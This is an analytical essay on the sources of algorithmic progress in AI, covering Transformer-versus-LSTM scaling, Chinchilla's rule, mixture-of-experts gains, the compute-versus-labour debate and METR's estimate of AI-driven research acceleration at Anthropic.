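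The size of the gain at a given amount of compute also depends on whether that amount is the Transformer's or the LSTM's. A Transformer trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP matches an LSTM trained with 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a gain of 28x. On the same curves, the gain is 1,400x if the Transformer is trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but only about 230x if the LSTM is trained with that amount.

### A bigger model or more text

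The other scale-dependent change in the study is in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws under which a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2 for the same increase in compute. This rule is named after Chinchilla, the model they trained to test it.

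Gundlach's team calculated the effect of the change instead of measuring it. They assumed that the loss follows the Chinchilla formula,

L = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They then worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule. Over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, that rule expands the text only 12-fold, compared with 100-fold under Chinchilla's. The data term B / Dᵝ then falls too slowly, and extra parameters cannot compensate.

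Forethought notes that Kaplan's and Chinchilla's rules are about equally good at 10²⁰ FLOP. In the MIT calculation, Chinchilla's rule gives a 3.7x efficiency gain over Kaplan's at 2023 compute levels. The gap between the rules narrows and then widens as compute grows, so the gain does not follow a single power law. It is also unclear which developers used Kaplan's rule, so some may not have gained 3.7x from adopting Chinchilla's.

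*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the total gain at 6,930x in its version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The November 2026 revision roughly halves that estimate.

| Change, at 2023 compute levels | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule | 725x | 352x |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 3.7x |
| Later refinements and mixture-of-experts | 2.6x | 2.6x |
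| Total | 6,930x | 3,360x |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the revised total on a logarithmic scale, where gains add instead of multiplying. That total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000x gain the team tried to explain. Better data and tokenizers, which the table leaves out, could explain some of the difference.

### Progress at a growing frontier and at fixed compute

The Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM grows with training compute, even without new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues use a trend in which the training compute of notable models rises 4.1-fold a year. By the fitted formula, this growth alone multiplies the gain over the LSTM by 4.1^0.3345, or about 1.6, each year. A developer who only made the model larger would therefore seem to make 60% algorithmic progress a year when compared with the LSTM, but none when compared with the previous year's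 Transformer.

Forethought uses the paper's first version to compare efficiency gains with growing and fixed training compute. As training compute grew between 2017 and 2025, efficiency relative to the LSTM rose 21,400-fold, doubling every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months.

The first version of the paper gives a gain of only 20x at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the revision gives that figure for 10¹⁶ FLOP instead. Forethought's number fits the curve better, because the formula gives 60x for the Transformer at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and multiplying by the 2.6x for later changes gives about 155x. Most of this gain at fixed compute came from the switch to the Transformer. Without it, only the 2.6x would remain, or about 13% a year over eight years.

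These results are more relevant to the long historical trend than to what Anthropic or OpenAI reported in 2026, because a lab comparing this year's methods with last year's is not using an LSTM as the baseline, which would inflate the gain. The study also covers only pretraining, so it cannot show whether gains from large-scale reinforcement learning depend on scale.

However, a steeper curve gives compute-rich labs a larger advantage. The first version reports an exponent of 0.094 for the Transformer, and dividing that by 1.3345 gives about 0.070 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 15% of an LSTM's reducible loss and about 19% of a Transformer's. Once everyone had adopted the Transformer, a lab with ten times as much compute as another had a larger lead in loss than before, whether or not it had invented the design.

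### How much rests on the LSTM

Without the LSTM, the revised total falls from 3,360x to about 10x. Nearly three quarters of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, therefore depends on how well the researchers trained the LSTM, a design that hardly anyone has used for large language models.

The researchers tuned the learning rate as carefully for the LSTM as for the Transformer, chose the better of one-layer and two-layer versions, and turned off a standard safeguard against overfitting because it made results worse. But they found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change its slope. They also left out later variants of the design. A 2012-style LSTM at 2023 scale is not a realistic alternative, because without the Transformer, researchers would presumably have spent the years after 2017 improving the LSTM.

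The extrapolation is also long. The largest Transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the six-FLOP rule, and 2023 compute levels are roughly 65,000 times higher. Because the formula raises compute to a power, a small error in the exponent becomes a large error in the gain. Changing the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction gives a revised total anywhere from 485x to 35,860x.

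The same sensitivity affects the estimates for changes that the team treats as independent of scale. The revised fits imply that the gain over the LSTM grows as C^0.33 for the Retro Transformer and about C^0.39 for the modern one. That difference is barely visible in the experiments, but extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, it would roughly double the gain from the refinements made since 2017.

Evidence from other studies is mixed on whether algorithmic changes make the scaling curve steeper. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites several studies which found that changing the model design or optimizer hardly affects the exponent. But a study of speech models also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs.

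An online critique, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects to drawing broad conclusions from the paper because the paper tested only six of the field's more than 40 innovations. The untested ones include Muon and the very sparse mixture-of-experts designs in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. This is a fair objection to the claim that little has improved since 2017, but a weaker one to the claim that large gains depend on scale, because mixture-of-experts also seems to be a large gain that depends on scale.

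### Mixture-of-experts models

An ordinary, or dense, Transformer uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Training compute depends on the active parameters, those that each token uses, so a developer can add experts with little extra computation per token. A model is sparser when a larger share of its parameters is inactive for each token.

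In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) varied sparsity, model size and training compute together. With no limit on the total number of parameters, sparser models had lower loss at every compute budget tested. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same at five budgets.

Abnar and colleagues also saw no significant difference between compute budgets in how fast loss fell as sparsity rose, but the same fall in loss saves a larger multiple of compute in a larger run. Suppose reducible loss scales as compute to the power −0.1 and a sparse design lowers the loss by 0.05. The compute gain is (1.0 / 0.95)¹⁰, or 1.7x, if the reducible loss was 1.0, and (0.5 / 0.45)¹⁰, or 2.9x, if a larger run had already brought it down to 0.5.

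A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the MIT paper *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimated compute savings from charts by Abnar and colleagues. A sparse model that uses an eighth of its experts for each token saves about 3x, and one that uses about a thirtieth saves about 6x. To reach these savings, the models need roughly three and six times as many training tokens per active parameter as a dense model, respectively. Many studies train sparse and dense models on similar amounts of text, which puts the sparse models at a disadvantage. That may explain why Gundlach's team found estimates of only about 2x in the literature.

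*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct evidence that the efficiency gain of mixture-of-experts models over dense models grows with training compute. Researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group trained over 300 models and found that the gain follows a power law in compute and also rises as the share of active experts falls. They predicted a gain of more than 7x at 10²² FLOP for a model with 3.1% of its experts active.

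One experiment compared a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, to a dense model with 6.1 billion, both trained on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model used about a seventh of the compute, yet it reached a slightly lower training loss and did slightly better on a set of tasks. However, the dense model was trained on about 160 tokens per parameter, eight times the Chinchilla ratio. A larger dense model trained on less text would have made better use of the same compute, so the gain over the best possible dense model is probably smaller than sevenfold.

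Other estimates differ widely. Forethought cites a scaling study that found a 20x gain at just 10²⁰ FLOP, far above what Tian and colleagues found. Still, a constant 2x looks too low. Replacing the 2x with 7x in the revised MIT total raises that total from 3,360x to about 12,000x and the scale-dependent share from 88% to 97%.

Sparse models save computation but not memory, because the chips must hold every expert, including the inactive ones. The sparse Ant Group model has almost three times as many parameters as the dense one it matched. When Abnar and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters, the best level of sparsity fell as training compute increased. A lab with few chips may therefore be unable to use the sparsest designs, even if it could perform the required computation. Sparser models also did worse at reading comprehension than denser ones with the same loss.

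### Compute-dependent and compute-independent methods

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago distinguish compute-independent innovations, which give similar gains in small and large training runs, from compute-dependent ones, which give large gains in large runs but little or nothing in small ones. They estimate from published results that the Transformer gave a gain of 20x to 50x and mixture-of-experts 7x to 11x, and they class both as compute-dependent. They estimate 1.7x each for rotary embeddings and layer normalisation, which they class as compute-independent.

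They then tested some of the methods in two versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1x means the method needed more compute than the baseline.

| Method | Class | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
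| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |

The compute-dependent methods improved with size, as the framework predicts, but neither reached 1x. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model slightly more than doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and all runs stopped after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps that full training requires. Still, the experiment does not support the claim that the compute-independent gains stay constant.

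The results are also partly inconsistent. Both compute-dependent methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, sparse attention by a wide margin, so by the paper's definition each should have a gain of at least 1x.

Multi-query attention fits poorly into either class, because it speeds up inference rather than lowering the loss. The paper reports that in the original 2019 experiments, the method left training time per token about the same but made generation twelve times faster, cutting the time per token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. The models in those experiments were small by later standards, so the benefit did not require scale. Researchers could also predict it without a large run, because when 32 attention heads share one set of stored data instead of each keeping its own, the model stores a thirty-second as much, whatever its size.

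Some gains shrink as compute grows, as Muon's advantage did in tests by Wen and colleagues. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering the training data helped small runs, but runs with enough compute did best without filtering. If such cases are common, part of what a lab with little compute gains from published methods would disappear in a large run.

### Paying at scale and being discoverable at scale

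A method that is most valuable in large training runs may still be easy to discover in small ones. The Chicago group's paper, *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, states that its classes concern where a method's benefits appear, and that researchers may first identify compute-dependent methods in small experiments. People often confuse the compute at which a method is most useful with the compute needed to develop it. Some have cited the group's work, for example, as evidence that the largest advances need a great deal of compute to develop.

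The Transformer's advantage was already clear at small scale. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2.5 million times less than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. At that scale the design already beat the best translation systems. In the MIT experiments it was ahead by 6x at 10¹⁵ FLOP, which a modern chip performs in about three seconds. That gain was large compared with the individual changes in the team's small-model tests, each of which was worth less than 2x. This weakens the argument in the first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that such innovations look modest at small scale and are therefore hard to identify early.

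A small test is more misleading when the curves cross. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites the speech study's finding that LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small scales, so comparing the two only at those scales would have led to choosing the wrong design for larger ones.

Even then, a series of small runs can reveal what a single run conceals. Suppose an old method has an exponent of 0.10 and a new one 0.11, and both reach a reducible loss of 1.0 at 10²⁰ FLOP. In smaller runs the new method loses:

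| Training compute | Old method's reducible loss | New method's reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2.51 | 2.75 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The new method does not outperform the old one in any of these comparisons, but the gap narrows steadily as compute grows. If both curves continue, the new method will give a 4x efficiency gain at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest of these runs uses only a millionth of that compute. Extrapolating from small runs is a realistic way to work. Tian and colleagues used scaling laws to predict their sevenfold gain before they trained the model that confirmed it.

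Hoffmann and colleagues discovered Chinchilla's rule in much the same way, but with far more compute. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and varied the model size within each. If they trained about ten models per budget, this set took roughly 5 × 10²² FLOP, over a thousand times as much as the Transformer experiments. Training Chinchilla itself then took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, 200 times the largest of the nine budgets.

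The discovery probably did not need that much compute. A single comparison at 10²⁰ FLOP would have shown almost no benefit, since the two rules are about equally good there. But even across small budgets, the best model size visibly follows a different slope from the one Kaplan's rule predicts. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to three causes: small models, a parameter count that left out the embeddings (which represent the vocabulary), and a warm-up phase that was too long for short runs. Careful analysis could have corrected the last two without more compute.

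Large runs still make discovery easier because, as Forethought points out, a growing gain becomes harder to miss, even if researchers implement the method badly. By the fitted formula, a Transformer that wasted 90% of its compute would look worse than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, where the full gain is only 6x, but would be about 67 times as efficient as the LSTM at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. A lab with large runs can therefore find scale-dependent methods with less skill than a lab with small runs, which needs good implementations, well-tuned baselines and some confidence that its scaling trends will continue.

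Reinforcement learning may be the strongest case for gains that labs can discover only at scale, because models below a certain level of ability may show no trend to extrapolate. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 100 attempts has less than a 10% chance of containing a success to learn from, whereas at one success in ten attempts the batch almost certainly contains several. Forethought considers it likely that this kind of training works better at scale, but knows of no study that measures its gain as a function of compute. The gain would be difficult to isolate in an experiment because the result also depends on the earlier pretraining and data.

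## Whether research compute or research labour limits progress

A lab can look for efficiency gains with more researchers or with more chips. If chips are the scarcer input, the labs that own the most of them should find the most efficiency gains. If researchers' time is scarcer, a large cluster helps much less, and a small lab with excellent staff may keep up. Researchers complain about queues of waiting experiments, but these queues do not show how much faster a lab would progress with twice the hardware.

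Economists describe such problems with a production function, a formula for calculating output from the quantities of inputs. Here the inputs are research labour and research compute, which combine into research effort, and that effort produces efficiency gains.

### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. A careful researcher may learn from five well-chosen experiments what a careless one learns from fifty, so skill can replace chips. The inputs are complements if each limits what the other can achieve. A lab that hires ten times as many researchers but buys no chips may only lengthen the wait to run experiments.

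In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula that covers both cases, the constant-elasticity form:

F = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

F is research effort, K is research compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, K^γ · L^(1−γ).

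Suppose a lab starts with one unit of each input, both with equal weight, and then increases its labour while its compute stays the same. Research effort grows as follows:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 1.98x | 2x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3x | 30x | No ceiling |

With equal weights, the table also applies to a lab that adds chips but not staff. At σ = 0.5, a hundred times the compute would less than double its research effort. Strong complementarity therefore favours compute-rich labs only as long as a shortage of compute would otherwise limit their research.

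Research effort, F, raises the quality of a lab's methods, A, at the rate θ · A^φ · F^λ, where θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. At λ = 0.5, doubling research effort makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last.

Whitfill and Wu asked whether AI systems that do research could improve their own methods ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, this happens when φ + λ is above 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if φ alone is above 1. Progress would then also keep accelerating with a constant human staff, which they find implausible.

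### Opposite answers from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies spend their money. A company that wants a certain research effort at the lowest cost will respond to higher wages by using more compute per employee. The better compute replaces labour, the stronger the response:

ln(K / L) = σ · ln(w / r) + constant

Here w is the average wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. The researchers used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from the data company PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI and the price of compute from chip rental rates. Wages came from financial statements where those existed, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports.

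Figures for research compute were the hardest to find. The news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

The result was σ = 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. At that value, a company whose wages double relative to the price of compute will use six times as much compute per employee.

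This calculation treats a FLOP as equally useful for research in 2014 and 2024. If researchers must test an idea in a run close to the size of the latest model, however, experiments become more expensive as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate with the number of near-frontier experiments, E, in place of research compute:

E = x · (research compute / training compute)

The factor x accounts for extrapolation from small tests to the final run. If a test at a thousandth of the final run's size is good enough, x is 1,000. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the lab also runs more experiments.

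| Data used | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Both answers start from the fact that wages made up a shrinking share of what the companies spent on research. If compute is priced per FLOP, it became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies were switching to it from labour. But training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages did. If the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments even as these became more expensive, they evidently couldn't do without them.

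The data cannot show which input is the right one. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar across samples and methods, but the 0.89 in the table is slightly below 1, and a value below 1 would mean that the inputs are not substitutes.

The near-frontier estimate has a more basic weakness. The researchers assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, so, as they acknowledge, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, which helps to explain the close fit. Epoch AI's later breakdown of OpenAI's spending in 2024 implies a very different ratio, with about nine dollars of other research compute for each dollar spent on final training runs. Using that ratio for every year would leave both estimates of σ unchanged, because a constant error in the ratio doesn't affect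 them. A ratio that shifted during the decade would affect them, and outsiders don't know whether it did.

Critics of the near-frontier version also cite history. The largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that labs could run must have fallen. If the supply triples each year and the largest run grows fourfold, that number falls by a quarter each year, to less than a quarter of its original level after five years. If the number of these experiments strictly limited efficiency progress, that progress should have slowed sharply. Outside estimates show no such slowdown, and those for recent years are mostly higher than those for the decade before.

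This is a good argument against σ = 0, but it doesn't rule out milder complementarity. Labs may have learned to extrapolate from smaller runs, which would raise x and make up for the lost experiments. More recent theory has not resolved this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* mentions that experimental compute could be a strong complement to labour but leaves that possibility out of its model.

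### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Data up to 2024 also predate the largest change in research labour, the use of AI agents to do much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look outsiders have had at a lab going through this change. The evaluators worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and saw internal data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, agent use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

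According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work on the estimate took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided its models for free for the analysis.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal benchmark index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8 times).

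That interval covers only the statistical error within one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x across other reasonable analysis choices, and at the low end there is almost no acceleration to explain. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4x. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

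AECI measures capability, which can rise because a lab trains with more compute or uses compute more efficiently. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If METR is right, Anthropic's compute efficiency must have accelerated by more than 1.9x.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before October 2025 Anthropic's training compute and its efficiency each grew threefold a year, so that effective compute grew ninefold. Benchmark scores of this kind rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so for scores to rise 1.9 times as fast, effective compute must grow by 9^1.9, or about 65-fold, a year. If training compute still grows threefold, efficiency must grow about 22-fold, which is 2.8 times the old rate on a logarithmic scale.

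The finding surprised the evaluators, who had expected ideas to get harder to find and progress to depend on growing compute, so that a marked acceleration would require a large increase in some other input. They now think that input was probably AI assistance. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for around 80% of the current acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a 1.9x speedup is 1.67x, which leaves 1.14x for everything else. METR adds that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

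Outsiders can't check this division. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give competitors a roadmap. thezvi reports that Anthropic also withheld a small amount of information from METR, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. Much of the redacted evidence that METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to fit it together.

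METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more details. Even if progress continues on current chips, a lab could still make faster progress with more of them.

### How much research compute can explain

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a lab can expand its experiments while its final runs grow no faster than before. Tadepalli makes use of this gap to argue that research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. He works with a Cobb–Douglas function:

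research output = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If research compute doubles and labour stays the same, output grows by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37. That would account for about half of a 1.9x speedup on a logarithmic scale (ln 1.37 / ln 1.9 = 0.31 / 0.64), which is the scale to use because the factors multiply. Effective labour would have to grow by a factor of 1.39^(1/0.55), or about 1.8, to supply the remaining factor of 1.39.

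The answer depends on the exponents assigned to labour and compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives cognitive labour an exponent of 0.7, because labour makes up around 70% of research and development spending in data from the US National Science Foundation. That leaves 0.3 for compute, so doubling compute makes progress only 1.23 times as fast, a third of the speedup. AI companies spend a far larger share of their research money on compute than an ordinary laboratory spends on equipment, so Tadepalli's compute exponent of 0.45 is more plausible for Anthropic than 0.3.

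Research compute may well have more than doubled, since Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If compute for experiments grew as much, the formula gives 5^0.45, or about 2.1x, which is more than the whole measured acceleration.

That inference would go too far. Part of the money paid for final training runs and for Claude's work inside the company. More importantly, Anthropic's research compute was surely already growing before October 2025. If ideas get harder to find, a lab needs some growth in its inputs just to keep progress steady, and only growth beyond the earlier trend can speed it up. Anthropic has not published the yearly figures needed to measure how far its research compute departed from that trend.

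The 1.9x in the example is also a speedup in capability. In the invented case above, efficiency had to speed up by 2.8x, and doubling research compute would account for only 30% of that.

Research compute could have contributed a great deal or fairly little. Tadepalli is right that METR's finding about training compute does not rule out a contribution from research compute, and Pachocki named compute investments among the main causes of OpenAI's acceleration. But METR had access to much more of Anthropic's data than Tadepalli did, and it still gave AI most of the credit.

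#### What researchers report about their own output

The evidence on labour is plentiful but poor. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reports that its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated a fourfold rise in output with the model Mythos Preview. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model put the figure at around 12x on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

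With Tadepalli's exponents, twelve times the labour would speed up research 3.9x with no extra chips. METR's central estimate is half that. Either the employees exaggerate, or labour and compute complement each other more strongly than a Cobb–Douglas function allows. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5 and equal weights, a twelvefold increase in labour raises research effort only 1.85x, almost exactly the measured speedup. This match deserves little weight, because the answers came from informal Slack polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence, and employees who do their own tasks twelve times as fast do not necessarily speed up the whole company by as much.

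Thomas Kwa (2026) gave a more modest estimate in a piece for METR that expressed only his own opinion. He guessed from the eightfold rise in merged code that researchers had become about 3.5 times as productive, which he thought would roughly double the pace of research. Tadepalli's exponents give the same answer, since 3.5^0.55 is 1.99. If research compute also doubled, the combined speedup would be 2.7x. That is more than the 1.9x rise in capability growth, but it is compatible with a larger speedup in efficiency.

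Labour and compute have also become hard to separate. In the production function, an agent that writes and debugs training code counts as labour, but Anthropic needs chips to run it. A lab with more chips can run more experiments and more agents to plan them, so METR's 80% for AI assistance and Tadepalli's half for research compute can partly overlap.

### A late start in reinforcement learning

The blogger nostalgebraist has proposed the late arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning as a rival explanation. On this view, scores rose unusually slowly before October 2025, and the later speedup is mostly the one-off effect of Anthropic first using this powerful method at full scale. This explanation does not require AI assistants or extra experiments to have made Anthropic's researchers much faster.

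The wider record gives this some support. The best scores on Epoch AI's index have risen by 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 points without them. A company that moved from the slower trend to the faster one around October 2025 would show a 2.3x acceleration, more than METR measured, even if its research was no more productive than before. Developers that switched earlier would show a smaller acceleration at that date, which fits the 1.4x that METR found for all developers together. METR lists unusually low growth in 2023–2025 as one reason it may have overestimated the speedup.

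The dates fit a one-off jump from reinforcement learning less well. Reinforcement learning had already helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet score seven points above its predecessor in early 2025, during METR's period of slower progress. A one-off jump should also fade as the new method becomes routine, but adding the newest models made the acceleration look larger. According to thezvi, METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9x, up from 1.7x in an earlier Anthropic document, because it included unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that three of these models finished training between July and October 2026.

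A shift towards reinforcement learning is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, because a lab can move FLOP from pretraining to reinforcement learning without its total growing any faster. Anthropic's scores over the coming year should help to distinguish the explanations. They should settle into a steady rise if nostalgebraist is right, but keep accelerating if AI assistance is responsible and keeps improving.

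### Making each experiment count

If a lab chose its experiments better, it would need fewer of them, so skill would substitute for compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is a benchmark of this skill, which it calls experimental taste and defines by the compute a researcher needs to reach a given result. If the best human expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and an AI model reaches it in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2x.

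The design separates judgement from programming:

1. The model under test acts as the Researcher. It describes an experiment in words and may not run any code of its own.
2. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the result.
3. The Researcher reads the report and designs the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

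The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data, training small language models and fine-tuning existing ones. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task using the same coding agent, but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

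Claude Opus 5.5 reached a compute multiplier of 2.3x (95% interval 1.15x to 4.37x). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt, including salary. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03x. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

If the result carried over to a frontier lab whose staff matched these experts, using Opus 5.5 would have the same effect as multiplying the lab's research compute by 2.3. With Tadepalli's exponent, that would multiply research output by 2.3^0.45, or about 1.45. There are good reasons to doubt that the result would carry over in full.

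The models' speed has improved more than the quality of their final results. Relative to the experts' results, that quality has doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration in late 2025. Recent models save compute mainly by reaching an expert's score sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found combinations and modifications of published methods, but no new inventions. The experts didn't invent anything either, so this partly reflects what anyone can do with one chip and 40 hours.

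The tasks also provide a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When the researchers withheld the scoring method in four of the tasks and left the model to devise its own, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison still had access to their scores.

Other tests suggest that models are even weaker on tasks that cannot be scored automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). TasteVal does not test how well models decide which problem to work on, which is part of research taste.

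Scale is the most serious limitation for the argument about compute. Forty hours on an H100 amount to about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of a final run of 10²⁶. TasteVal shows that good judgement can replace small experiments, but it does not test whether people or models can tell from small experiments which methods will work in a large run. It is discouraging that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for random variation, whereas the best human experts measured that variation at the start and later ignored any improvement smaller than it.

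Good judgement may itself require compute. Opus 5.0 did better when it wrote more reasoning between experiments. A version that forced it to keep reasoning while experiments ran was 1.38 times as efficient with chip time (95% interval 0.86x to 2.18x) but cost 53% more in total. A lab that saves on experiments this way shifts some of its compute from experiments to reasoning.

#### The expenditure horizon

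In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which compares AI agents with people by total cost, including wages, compute for experiments and the cost of running the AI. For small budgets, an AI agent usually achieves more per dollar than a person. As the budget grows, the agent runs out of useful ideas sooner than a person does. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which people start to achieve more per dollar.

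METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each step, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each further 1% gain in speed. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500, a figure METR considers very uncertain.

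Six AI models then started from the contest's March 2026 record, each with up to $10,000 per run. At $2,500 per 1% gain, people would have gained about 4% with $10,000. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

This conflicts with TasteVal less than it appears to. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84x on TasteVal, slightly below the human experts, and METR ran its test before Opus 5.5 existed. Savings are also harder to find in the speedrun, because dozens of people had already spent two years removing the obvious waste.

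Labour is the main constraint when experiments need little compute, as in the speedrun. A full training run there takes less than two minutes, so contestants can try almost anything they think of, yet each small gain still takes two days of skilled work. The contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

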